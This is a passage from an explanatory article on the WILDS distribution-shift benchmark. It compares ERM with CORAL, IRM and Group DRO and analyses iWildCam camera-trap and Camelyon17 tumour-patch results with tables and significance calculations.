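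Sampling every group equally often, without adaptive weights, produced most of Group DRO's gain over ERM on CelebA but no gain on a dataset of sentence pairs. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for equal sampling and 88.9% for Group DRO. On the sentence pairs, it was 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for equal sampling and 77.7% for Group DRO.

### How the algorithms ran on WILDS

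CORAL and IRM need several examples from the same domain in each minibatch because they compute statistics or gradients for each domain. Many WILDS datasets have hundreds or thousands of domains, so a minibatch can't include all of them. For these two methods, Koh and colleagues sampled a few domains and then, by default, eight examples from each, so a minibatch of 32 held four domains. For Group DRO, they drew each example independently, with every domain equally likely. The total batch size was the same for all three methods and standard training.

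CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all sampled domains uniformly, regardless of how many examples each domain had, so a camera with 20 photos contributed as much as one with 2,000. CORAL and IRM therefore differ from ERM both by adding a penalty and by giving more weight to small domains. With the penalty weight set to zero, they would be ERM with every domain weighted equally.

The developers tuned each model's general settings, such as its learning rate, with ERM and reused them for the other algorithms. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, and kept the default step size of 0.01 for Group DRO. They used the same validation sets as for ERM to choose the penalty weights and when to stop training. Stopping early also kept the training loss above zero, which Group DRO needs.

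### The 28 comparisons

The table gives the test scores under the official splits, with standard deviations in brackets. Scores above ERM are in bold.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 15.1 (4.9) | **32.8** (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (1.1) | 28.4 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) |
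| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 15.6 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.5) | 22.4 (0.6) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | – | – | 47.9 (2.0) |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | **66.3** (2.1) | **65.6** (1.3) | **70.0** (2.0) |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.0 (1.4) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.8 (0.8) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) |

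ERM's 51.2 on GlobalWheat is for all the test photos, while the 49.6 in the earlier table of gaps was for half of them.

Only four of the 28 scores are higher than ERM's, and three of those are on CivilComments, the only pure subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues attribute the CORAL and IRM gains on that dataset to balanced sampling, not to the penalties. Even Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%. The fourth higher score is CORAL's on iWildCam, where its 1.8-point lead is not much larger than the spread of ERM's score across seeds.

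The other 24 scores are all lower than ERM's. Some of the differences are small, such as those on Amazon and FMoW, but eight are larger than five points, not counting PovertyMap, whose scores are correlations. IRM did worst overall, with the lowest score of the three algorithms on six of the eight datasets that involve new domains and work with all three.

### RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and GlobalWheat

In RxRx1, the model identifies the genetic treatment that cells received. The developers treated each of the 33 training experiments as a domain. The ID scores below are from the train-to-train comparison.

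| Algorithm | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 (0.4) | 29.9 (0.4) | 6.0 |
| CORAL | 34.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 5.6 |
| IRM | 9.9 (1.4) | 8.2 (1.1) | 1.7 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) | 5.1 |

IRM has the smallest gap between its scores on familiar and new experiments, but it produces by far the worst model, scoring about equally badly on both. A small gap is a good result only if the OOD score is also high.

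The experiments all have nearly the same number of images, about 1,230, so sampling them uniformly changes almost nothing. Group DRO's 6.9-point drop must therefore come mostly from reweighting the experiments during training. Koh and colleagues note that the experiments use four different cell types, which is a problem for methods that treat all domains alike. Three of the 33 training experiments use the rare cell type on which models do worst. Group DRO probably gave these a lot of weight, although that cell type is also rare in the test set.

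On OGB-MolPCBA, each domain is a training scaffold, with about eight molecules on average. The algorithms failed to fit even the training data. ERM's average precision on the training molecules was 36.1, even with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and makes the training data harder to fit. Without dropout, CORAL reached 20.0 and IRM 15.9. Their test scores were close to these, at 17.9 and 15.6, so the low scores came from learning too little rather than from failing to generalize.

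Koh and colleagues add that the algorithms suit problems where each domain has a decent number of examples. The model for this dataset has 300 features, so CORAL's covariance matrices each have 45,150 distinct entries. Eight molecules are far too few to estimate them, and the differences that CORAL penalizes would mostly be noise. Uniform sampling may also have hurt all three algorithms, since it gives a scaffold with one molecule the same weight as a scaffold with hundreds. The developers published no run with uniform sampling alone on this dataset, so how much it hurt them is unknown.

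Group DRO was the only one of the three methods run on GlobalWheat, with each of the 18 European sessions as a domain. CORAL and IRM are designed for models that make one prediction from one set of features, and adapting them to a model that draws many boxes in a photo is not straightforward. Group DRO scored 76.2 to ERM's 77.1 on familiar sessions, and 47.9 to ERM's 51.2 on the test sessions. With three seeds and a spread of about two points, the test result alone is weak evidence that Group DRO is worse. But Group DRO also scored lower on the validation sessions from Asia and Africa, 66.2 to 68.6, where the spread was only 0.4.

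### What the penalty search chose

Koh and colleagues report the penalty weights chosen for seven datasets. The IRM weight was 1, the smallest value tried, on all seven. The CORAL weight was 0.1, also the smallest value tried, on Camelyon17, OGB-MolPCBA, FMoW and PovertyMap, and 1 on Amazon and Py150. For CivilComments, the paper gives a CORAL weight of 10 and describes it as the lowest value, but 10 is the highest value in the range listed elsewhere in the paper.

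Where the search picked the smallest penalty in its range, an even smaller one might have done better. With a penalty of zero, CORAL and IRM would differ from ERM only in their uniform sampling. The validation data therefore gave little sign that making the features more alike across domains would help. Some of the losses in the table may also be partly due to the limited search range. If the search had included zero, it could have turned off the penalties wherever they did harm, and CORAL and IRM might have ended up closer to ERM, though this would not have put them ahead of it.

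The smallest value was not necessarily a weak penalty, either. IRM's poor fit on OGB-MolPCBA came with a weight of 1.

### Were the settings unfair to the new algorithms?

ERM had an advantage because the other methods reused its general settings. On RxRx1, for example, the developers tried 12 combinations of learning rate, regularization and warm-up length for ERM. They then tried three configurations of CORAL, four of IRM and one of Group DRO, all with the settings that worked best for ERM. A penalty changes the loss that the model minimizes, so the best learning rate may change too.

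The objection is particularly relevant to Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues got their best results on two image datasets after raising the $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps a model's parameters small, from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1. On RxRx1, WILDS used the ERM setting of 0.00001. Early stopping can have a similar effect, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments it was enough alone for large gains on all three datasets. But they also chose settings with worst-group accuracy in mind, which the WILDS developers did not do for Group DRO on most datasets.

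Koh and colleagues were optimistic about future algorithms for two reasons. First, most existing methods were meant for other problems, such as CORAL for adapting to a known test domain and Group DRO for subpopulation shift. This is true of those two, but IRM was designed for domain generalization and did worst of the three. Second, WILDS has many more training domains than earlier datasets, and extra information about them, which new algorithms might be able to use. The three algorithms had access to the same domains, and using them mostly gave worse results than ERM, so this hope depended on methods that did not yet exist. Later work proposed some, and also tuned ERM better.

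### The same result in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached a similar conclusion the same year, without this imbalance in tuning. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed and compared ERM with eight other algorithms on seven image datasets. They held out each domain in turn as the test domain and gave each algorithm its own random search over 20 settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

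They chose the final models in three ways: with held-out data from the training domains, by leaving out one training domain at a time, or with data from the test domain itself. The last is not a fair test, since it uses data that would not be available in practice, but it gives an idea of what better model selection could achieve. These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets for the algorithms that WILDS also tested:

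| Algorithm | Held-out training data | One training domain left out | Test-domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

None of the eight algorithms beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three methods. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. Some of the progress that earlier papers reported may therefore have come from comparing new algorithms with a weak version of ERM, although the older algorithms might also improve with the same techniques.

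On Colored MNIST, a dataset from the IRM paper, IRM's accuracy depends heavily on how its penalty weight is chosen. The link between colour and label changes across domains, so IRM should learn to ignore colour. With models chosen on test-domain data, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With models chosen on held-out training data, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. A good setting for IRM existed, but data from the training domains could not identify it because colour still helped predict the label there.

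DomainBed's main weakness is that some of its domains are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask whether it is reasonable to expect a model trained on photos to recognise cartoons. WILDS has more realistic domains, but the algorithms were tuned less, which is its main weakness.

In DomainBed, IRM and Group DRO were only one or two points behind ERM on average, but in WILDS they sometimes fell short by a quarter of ERM's score or more. Both collections include camera-trap photos. IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2% on DomainBed's version, Terra Incognita, but on iWildCam IRM got less than half of ERM's score. The two experiments used different metrics (accuracy for Terra Incognita, macro F1 for iWildCam), tuning and numbers of cameras, so this comparison can't establish which difference made IRM fail on iWildCam.

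## iWildCam: recognising animals at new camera locations

iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 Wildlife Conservation Society camera traps in several parts of the world. A model has to give each photo one of 182 labels. One label is "empty", for photos without an animal, which can result when wind or rising heat triggers a camera. Empty photos make up 34% of the data, ocellated turkeys 8% and great curassows 6%. The ten most common labels cover about 69% of the photos.

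Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random:

| Set | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | training cameras, other days | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

A triggered camera usually takes a burst of photos. The developers kept each burst in a single set, so that near-copies of training photos would not end up in the test sets. They also removed test photos of any species that was missing from the training set. iWildCam therefore never tests a model on a species absent from its training photos, although such species would often appear if ecologists used the model in another region.

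### What macro F1 measures

Macro F1, as noted earlier, averages one score per label, including "empty". That score, F1, combines the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct (*precision*) with the share of the label's photos that the model finds (*recall*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct uses of the label}}{\text{photos with the label} + \text{uses of the label}}$$

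Take an invented test set of 100 photos:

| Label | Photos with the label | Model's uses of the label | Correct uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 70 | 72 | 68 | 95.8 |
| turkey | 25 | 27 | 23 | 88.5 |
| ocelot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 33.3 |

The model classifies 92 of the 100 photos correctly, and its macro F1 is 72.5. If it had mistaken the one ocelot it recognised for a turkey, its accuracy would fall by one point, to 91%. But its F1 would drop to zero for ocelots and to 86.8 for turkeys, so its macro F1 would fall by almost 12 points, to 60.9.

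This sensitivity is deliberate, but it makes the metric unstable when a species has only a few test photos. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested a classifier for British wildlife on 20,212 photos of 14 species. Only three photos, all from one burst, showed muntjac, a small deer, and the model got them all wrong. Its macro F1 was 85.0, but would have been 91.5 without the muntjac.

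### Two metrics, two results

The next table shows test scores for the standard model and the alternatives, with standard deviations over three seeds in brackets. Besides the three algorithms described earlier, the developers tried reweighting the training data so that every label counted equally.

| Algorithm | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
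|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 75.7 (0.3) | 71.6 (2.5) |
| CORAL | 43.5 (3.5) | 32.8 (0.1) | 73.7 (0.4) | 73.3 (4.3) |
| Equal label weights | 42.2 (1.4) | 26.2 (1.4) | 70.8 (1.5) | 68.8 (1.6) |
| Group DRO | 37.5 (1.7) | 23.9 (2.1) | 71.6 (2.7) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| IRM | 22.4 (7.7) | 15.1 (4.9) | 59.9 (8.1) | 59.8 (3.7) |

At new cameras, ERM's macro F1 falls by 16 points, about a third, while its accuracy falls by only 4.1 points. The accuracy drop is too small to mean much, because accuracy differs by 6.8 points between the ID validation set (82.5) and the ID test set (75.7), which come from the same cameras on different days. Macro F1 is similar on those two sets (48.8 and 47.0), so its drop at new cameras stands out clearly.

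The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. At new cameras, Group DRO is about as accurate as ERM, and its accuracy is slightly higher there than at familiar ones, but its macro F1 is 7.1 points lower than ERM's. ERM had a higher macro F1 on the validation cameras than on the test cameras but a lower accuracy (62.7 against 71.6), partly because fewer of the validation photos were empty. Validation scores are therefore an uncertain guide to test scores.

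Accuracy may hold up because the ability to tell whether a photo contains an animal transfers to new places more easily than the ability to name the animal. The developers published no results by species that would settle this for iWildCam, but other data fit the explanation. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms for identification*, a model trained on US photos named the species correctly 96.8% of the time, but between 36% and 91% of the time on outside datasets. Accuracy fell much less for a companion model that only separated empty photos from the rest, from 97.3% to between 91% and 94%.

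Giving every species equal weight in training lowered macro F1 at both familiar and new cameras, even though macro F1 counts all species equally. Giving a rare species more weight does not add any photos of it. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) measured how much the number of photos matters, using 47,279 Canadian images. At familiar cameras, average recall was 97% for classes with more than 1,000 images, but 75% for classes with fewer than 500, where it also varied widely between classes.

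### Why IRM may have failed so badly

IRM performed poorly even on familiar cameras, where its macro F1 was less than half of ERM's. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of IRM's penalty is too low for cameras with few photos, though they did not test this.

The penalty is the square of a gradient, and a minibatch gives only a noisy estimate of that gradient. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. The usual implementation therefore splits a camera's photos in the minibatch into two halves, computes the gradient on each and multiplies the results. If the halves are independent samples, the product is correct on average.

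They are not independent if the camera has so few photos that the minibatch contains all of them. Let $g$ be the camera's true average gradient. If one half gives $g+\delta$, the other must give $g-\delta$, and the estimate becomes

$$(g+\delta)(g-\delta) = g^2 - \delta^2$$

This is too low by $\delta^2$, and it is negative whenever $\delta$ is larger than $g$ in magnitude. When the penalty is negative, training can lower the total loss by making the two halves disagree. With the default of eight photos per camera in a minibatch, the full effect would occur at cameras with eight or fewer training photos, and a weaker effect at cameras with somewhat more. Some cameras in iWildCam have few enough photos for this to matter.

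### Backgrounds and species mixes

Koh and colleagues suspect that the model links backgrounds to species, as with the fence and the cows, but they did not test this on iWildCam. Guessing from the background would work well at familiar cameras, because most of the animals at any one camera belong to a few species. Jeon, Tian and colleagues found in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) that the two most common classes at a camera made up 71% of its photos on average, across 546 cameras.

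Earlier experiments had come close to a direct test. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) selected 20 cameras in the American Southwest to keep the region and its species roughly the same. They trained a classifier on ten of the cameras and tested it on those ten and on nine others. They then repeated the experiment with photos cropped to boxes that crowdworkers had drawn around the animals, which removed most of the background.

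Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, tested three newer classifiers on the same photos. They used the full photos, photos cropped with MegaDetector, a model that finds animals without naming the species, and crops with the remaining background erased. The table gives accuracy excluding empty photos.

| Classifier | Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap (rounded) |
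|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (2018) | whole photo | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22 |
| Inception-v3 (2018) | cropped animal | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11 |
| Average of three classifiers (2024) | whole photo | 84.6 | 55.9 | 29 |
| Average of three classifiers (2024) | cropped animal | 89.0 | 75.7 | 13 |
| Average of three classifiers (2024) | cropped animal, background erased | 87.3 | 73.5 | 14 |

Cropping roughly halves the gap, which is good evidence that the background causes part of it. But the test is not pure, because a cropped animal also fills more of the classifier's input. The extra detail probably explains why accuracy rose at familiar cameras too.

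Erasing the rest of the background did not reduce the gap any further. The tool that cut out the animals worked poorly on infrared photos and small animals, so errors in the cut-outs may have hidden a benefit. The 2024 results for new cameras are also weaker evidence than those from 2018, because all the photos come from the single new camera in the validation set. Still, both experiments leave a gap of more than ten points after most of the background is gone. Lighting, viewing angle, distance and the type of camera also differ between locations, and cropping removes none of these differences. (A related approach, pasting cut-out animals onto other backgrounds for training, gave Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, an 8% relative gain at new locations, with backgrounds taken from those locations.)

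Beery and colleagues thought that species mix probably did not explain the loss, because the overall shares of the species were similar in the two test sets. But those shares are totals over all the cameras in each set, and their counts show that each camera had its own mix. A model can learn to link the scene at each camera to particular species, and those links would fail at new cameras even if the totals matched.

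Adding more photos from the same cameras does little to improve accuracy at new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images per camera, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Going from two training cameras to ten did not help either, although they expected that many more cameras would narrow the gap between familiar and new locations. That gap is still large in iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras.

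The mix of animals also changes over time at a single camera. Jeon and colleagues started from BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on images of living things, and fine-tuned it on all the labelled photos a camera had taken so far. They then tested it on that camera's next period, usually about a month, and averaged accuracy over species so that rare species counted as much as common ones. Over 20 cameras, simple fine-tuning scored 53.2%, well below the 75.8% of BioCLIP 2 without any fine-tuning. With a loss that corrects for rare species and an update to only a small part of the model, the score rose to 82.2%. The same method reached 90.4% when the training photos covered the whole period, including the months of the test photos. Vegetation and light also change with the seasons, so the 8-point difference is not due to species alone, but it does show that a model can be less accurate on later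 photos from a camera it was trained on. The ID test photos in iWildCam come from randomly chosen days scattered among the training days, so the ID score of 47.0 leaves out most of this change over time.

### What the baselines left out

Some of the labels in iWildCam are wrong. Some ecologists give every photo in a burst the same species label, even if the animal has left the frame, while others label each photo separately. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports the same problem in LILA BC, the online library that hosts iWildCam's source photos, where a detector found no animal in many photos with a species label. Photos labelled as empty can also contain animals. Fergus checked 48 of these in which his system had detected an animal, and at least five did contain one.

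Koh and colleagues point out that label noise limits the score any model can reach, but affects familiar and new cameras equally. That should be true on average, because they assigned the cameras at random. Mislabelled bursts may still widen the gap between familiar and new cameras in another way. If a photo labelled "ocelot" shows only background, a model can fit the label only by linking that background to ocelots. This could help on other bursts from the same camera, but not at a new one.

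The baselines also treat each photo separately, although people who label camera-trap images often look through the whole burst when one frame is unclear. Beery and colleagues tested a similar approach by using the model's most confident answer for each burst. On whole photos, the error fell from 41.0% to 34.5% at new cameras and from 19.1% to 17.7% at familiar ones, which narrowed the gap between them from about 22 to 17 percentage points.

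The leading entries in the public competition that iWildCam comes from used both bursts of photos and MegaDetector. Koh and colleagues left the detector out because its training photos are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult, and because boxes around animals cost much more to collect than species labels. They accept entries that use a detector on the leaderboard but mark them separately.

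A detector would probably raise the scores, since finding animals transfers to new cameras better than naming them. In the 2018 experiments, the detection score (average precision) fell from about 77 at familiar cameras to 71 at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when the detector could use the best photo of each burst. But a detector does not solve the problem of empty photos. Vyskočil and Picek tried labelling a photo as empty whenever MegaDetector found nothing, and accuracy was only about 50%. It rose to about 67% when they ran a second classifier on those whole photos.

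### How much of the drop comes from the shift?

Koh and colleagues ran only a train-to-train comparison on iWildCam, relying on the random assignment of cameras to balance difficulty. They expect a gap this large would remain under a stricter comparison. But they note that the cameras vary a lot, and suggest that future work measure the gap with a test-to-test or mixed-to-test comparison.

Random assignment does not always balance difficulty, as the 20 cameras from the American Southwest suggest. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested several models that had not been trained on photos from any of these cameras. CLIP, a general model pretrained on pairs of images and text, scored 39.1% on photos from the ten original training cameras and 34.7% on photos from the nine original test cameras. Two related models scored 4.9 and 6.6 points lower on the test cameras. The test cameras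 are therefore harder for models trained on neither group, which probably explains some of the 11-point gap that remained on cropped animals in 2018. The exact share is uncertain because the models' overall accuracy was low. iWildCam should be better balanced because it has 48 test cameras rather than nine, but how much better will be unknown until someone runs a similar comparison on it.

### Moving models to new regions

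In iWildCam, training and test cameras come from the same pool of locations. Ecologists often want to use a model in a region with no training data, which is a harder test. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, warned that accuracy sometimes collapses in such cases because both the backgrounds and the species are new. They proposed using a general detector to find the animals and then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled photos from the new region.

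Recent results still show large losses in accuracy at new locations. Santamaria and colleagues added a small trainable part to CLIP and trained it on photos from the Serengeti. The model scored 84.8% on other Serengeti photos and 16.2% on photos from the nine US cameras. Comparing these two numbers exaggerates the effect of changing location, since the US data have different species and a different list of possible answers. It is fairer to compare the model with the original CLIP, which scored 34.7% on the same US photos, so the Serengeti training cut accuracy there by more than half. Their method, which adds written descriptions of each image, scored 40.0%, only about five points above the original CLIP.

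Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, tested transfer between three regions of Japan by training on two and testing on the third. They used 12,642 cropped animal images, mostly night-time infrared. Scores for the hardest region, Wakayama, were 16 to 27 points below the average of the other two with each of four pretrained models. A classifier on top of one of these models often labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer, the most common species in the dataset, with 97% to 99% confidence.

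Specialised algorithms did little to improve results in Wakayama, much as in WILDS. With a fully fine-tuned model, accuracy there was 72.4% for ERM, 71.0% for Group DRO and 72.8% for SWAD, which averages the model's parameters over many training steps. In a smaller experiment that trained only the final classifier, Group DRO narrowed the macro F1 gap between Wakayama and the other regions from 14.3 to 8.5 points, almost entirely because the score in the Mie region fell from 53.6 to 43.0. Wakayama's score rose only from 37.1 to 37.5.

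Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the Wakayama data themselves, but another of their results suggests that much of it comes from distribution shift. They held out one Wakayama camera position at a time and fine-tuned a model on the others. Accuracy on the held-out position ranged from 78.4% to 97.5%, always above the 72.5% that a model trained on the other two regions reached for Wakayama as a whole. More relevant training data would not have helped if the Wakayama photos were simply hard to identify.

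Performance fell less in the British study, but its scores on familiar data were misleading. Fergus fine-tuned an openly available European classifier on 42,719 cropped animals from Britain. Macro F1 was 99.1 on held-out crops from the same archive. On independent British photos it was 85.0 when any squirrel label counted as correct for either squirrel species, and 77.8 when the model had to name the exact species. The two tests differ in more than location, because the independent photos include empty ones and cover only 14 of the 28 classes. Training on a tenth of the crops gave almost the same result on the independent photos as training on all the crops (83.8 against 83.9, averaged over three seeds). This matches what Beery and colleagues found in 2018.

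Many of the errors in the British test were labels for species that do not occur in the test photos. The classifier labelled 407 photos of roe deer as fallow deer, one such species that was in its training data. Fine-tuning a newer pretrained model in the same way reduced this to 126. Both versions also gave an animal label to 848 of the 2,857 empty photos, because the detector passed boxes with no animal in them to the classifier, which had no "empty" label.

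Losses also vary widely from camera to camera. Without any training on the individual sites, BioCLIP 2 had an accuracy above 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras that Jeon and colleagues studied, and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They tried to use the model's confidence to predict each camera's group before anyone had labelled photos from the site. The correlation was only moderate, and many cameras did not follow it.

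## Camelyon17: detecting tumours at a new hospital

Camelyon17 tests the same kind of shift as iWildCam, but with five hospitals instead of 323 cameras. Breast cancer often spreads to the lymph nodes first, so pathologists check for it there by examining thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. The model receives a small square from a digital scan of such a slice and has to decide whether the middle of the square contains tumour. Standard training loses 22.9 points at the new hospital, and its score there varies widely between runs that differ only in random seed. This makes it hard to tell whether one training method is better than another.

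### From 50 slides to 455,954 patches

The slides come from a competition, also called CAMELYON17, that collected 1,000 scanned slides from five Dutch hospitals. Competitors had to work out how far the cancer had spread in each patient. The training and test slides both came from all five hospitals, so the competition did not measure how well a model transfers to a new one. WILDS uses the only 50 slides, ten per hospital, that have tumour outlines drawn by pathologists.

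A scanned slide has roughly 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, far more than an ordinary image model can process at once. The WILDS developers shrank each slide to a quarter of its width and height and cut it into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. They labelled a patch as tumour if the central 32 by 32 pixels included any tumour. A normal patch has no tumour there and at least 20% normal tissue.

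The dataset includes almost every tumour patch and an equal number of normal ones, so a model that guesses scores 50%. Real slides usually contain far more normal tissue than tumour, so accuracy on these balanced patches doesn't show how many false alarms a pathologist would get from a whole slide.

| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
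| OOD validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Camelyon17 has no ID test set, because the developers reasoned that nobody in practice would have labels for a random sample of a slide's patches but not for the rest. All its ID scores therefore come from the ID validation set. These scores are inflated because neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds, so a held-out patch can share most of its pixels with a training patch. A high ID score shows that a model has learned these 30 slides, but not that it would do well on a new slide from the same hospital. The ID-OOD gap therefore includes whatever accuracy a model would lose on any new slide, regardless of hospital.

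### Staining

Lymph-node tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories stain it with dyes that colour cell nuclei differently from the material around them. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the same kind of tissue can look paler or darker at one hospital than at another. Work on a variant of the same slides found that staining was the main difference between the hospitals. Their patients may also differ in age, severity of illness and cancer subtype.

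An invented example shows how much a change in colour can reduce accuracy. Suppose that tumour patches at the training hospitals have an average darkness of 0.6 and normal patches 0.4, and that a model classifies everything above 0.5 as a tumour. If a new hospital's stain makes every patch 0.2 lighter, the averages fall to 0.4 for tumour patches and 0.2 for normal ones. The model now labels everything normal and scores 50%, although the tumours are still just as easy to tell from normal tissue. A model that used the shape and arrangement of the cells would be unaffected.

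The developers chose the most distinctive-looking of the five hospitals for the test set, so the test score describes a hard case among them. The standard model reached 84.9% at the validation hospital, which is also absent from the training data.

### The baseline scores

The developers trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularization strength, trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept the model from the epoch that did best at the validation hospital. Because the results varied so much, they ran each algorithm with ten random seeds instead of the usual three. Standard deviations across seeds are in brackets.

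| Tested on | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (ID) | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

The algorithms rank in opposite orders at the validation and test hospitals. CORAL and IRM tie for first at the validation hospital, followed by Group DRO and then ERM. At the test hospital, ERM comes first and CORAL last. Choosing by score at the validation hospital would have meant picking CORAL or IRM, which did 6 to 11 points worse than ERM at the test hospital.

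The scores at the validation hospital also overestimate performance at a new hospital, because the developers used the validation hospital to decide when to stop training. Picking the best of several epochs raises the average and narrows the spread, which partly explains why the spread for ERM is only 3.1 points at the validation hospital, compared with 6.4 at the test hospital.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

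The standard deviations describe single runs. An average over $n$ runs is more precise, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. For ERM and CORAL with ten seeds, this is $\sqrt{(6.4^2 + 7.7^2)/10} = 3.2$ points. The table below gives the same calculation for all three algorithms, and repeats it for three seeds on the assumption that the averages and spreads stayed the same.

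| Compared with ERM | ERM's lead at the test hospital | SE with 10 seeds | Lead ÷ SE | SE with 3 seeds | Lead ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.3 |

To be significant at the 5% level, a lead has to be about 2.1 standard errors with ten seeds per algorithm and about 2.8 with three. With ten seeds, only ERM's lead over CORAL is significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 17 points. IRM is probably worse than ERM, but the interval for its deficit includes zero (−1 to 13 points). The results give no reason to think that Group DRO and ERM differ, and confirming a true difference of 1.9 points between them would take roughly a hundred runs of each.

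Three seeds would be too few to confirm any of the leads over ERM, because an algorithm would have to score about 16 points above or below ERM for three runs of each to show the difference reliably. The WILDS developers therefore ask for ten seeds in Camelyon17 leaderboard submissions. They also list methods that change image colours or start from pretrained models in a separate track.

CORAL's advantage at the validation hospital is 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the reversal in the rankings may be partly chance. The firmest conclusion from the table is that CORAL, with the settings the developers chose, does worse than ERM at this test hospital.

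### Adding one slide from the new hospital

In a small mixed-to-test comparison, the developers also moved one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital to the training set and tested on the other nine. The slide held roughly 5,100 patches, about 6% of the original test set and less than 2% of the new training set. Accuracy on the nine slides rose from 71.0% (6.3) to 82.9% (9.8).

The gain of 11.9 points has a standard error of 3.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At least half of the 22.9-point gap therefore comes from the shift. The rest could be because the test slides are harder, because one slide is too little to learn a hospital's staining from, or because the ID score of 93.2 is inflated. The developers think the comparison probably understates what a model could achieve with more data from the test hospital. They moved only one slide to keep enough test data for a precise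 score.

Results varied more across seeds with the extra slide than without it, so some runs must have benefited much more than others.

### How the stopping rule hides the spread

An earlier study by other researchers found that models with nearly the same ID score can have very different OOD scores. This is called *underspecification*, because the training data and the ID score do not determine how the model will behave on other data. The main text of the WILDS paper reports little underspecification. Excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points for OOD scores and 2.0 for ID scores. The Camelyon17 standard deviations, 6.4 for OOD and 5.2 for ID, appear to fit this finding.

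The appendix of the same paper has results that point the other way. They come from the runs mentioned earlier, in which the developers chose models on ID validation data instead. On Camelyon17, this almost eliminated the spread in ID scores:

| Model chosen on | Training hospitals (ID) | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| the validation hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
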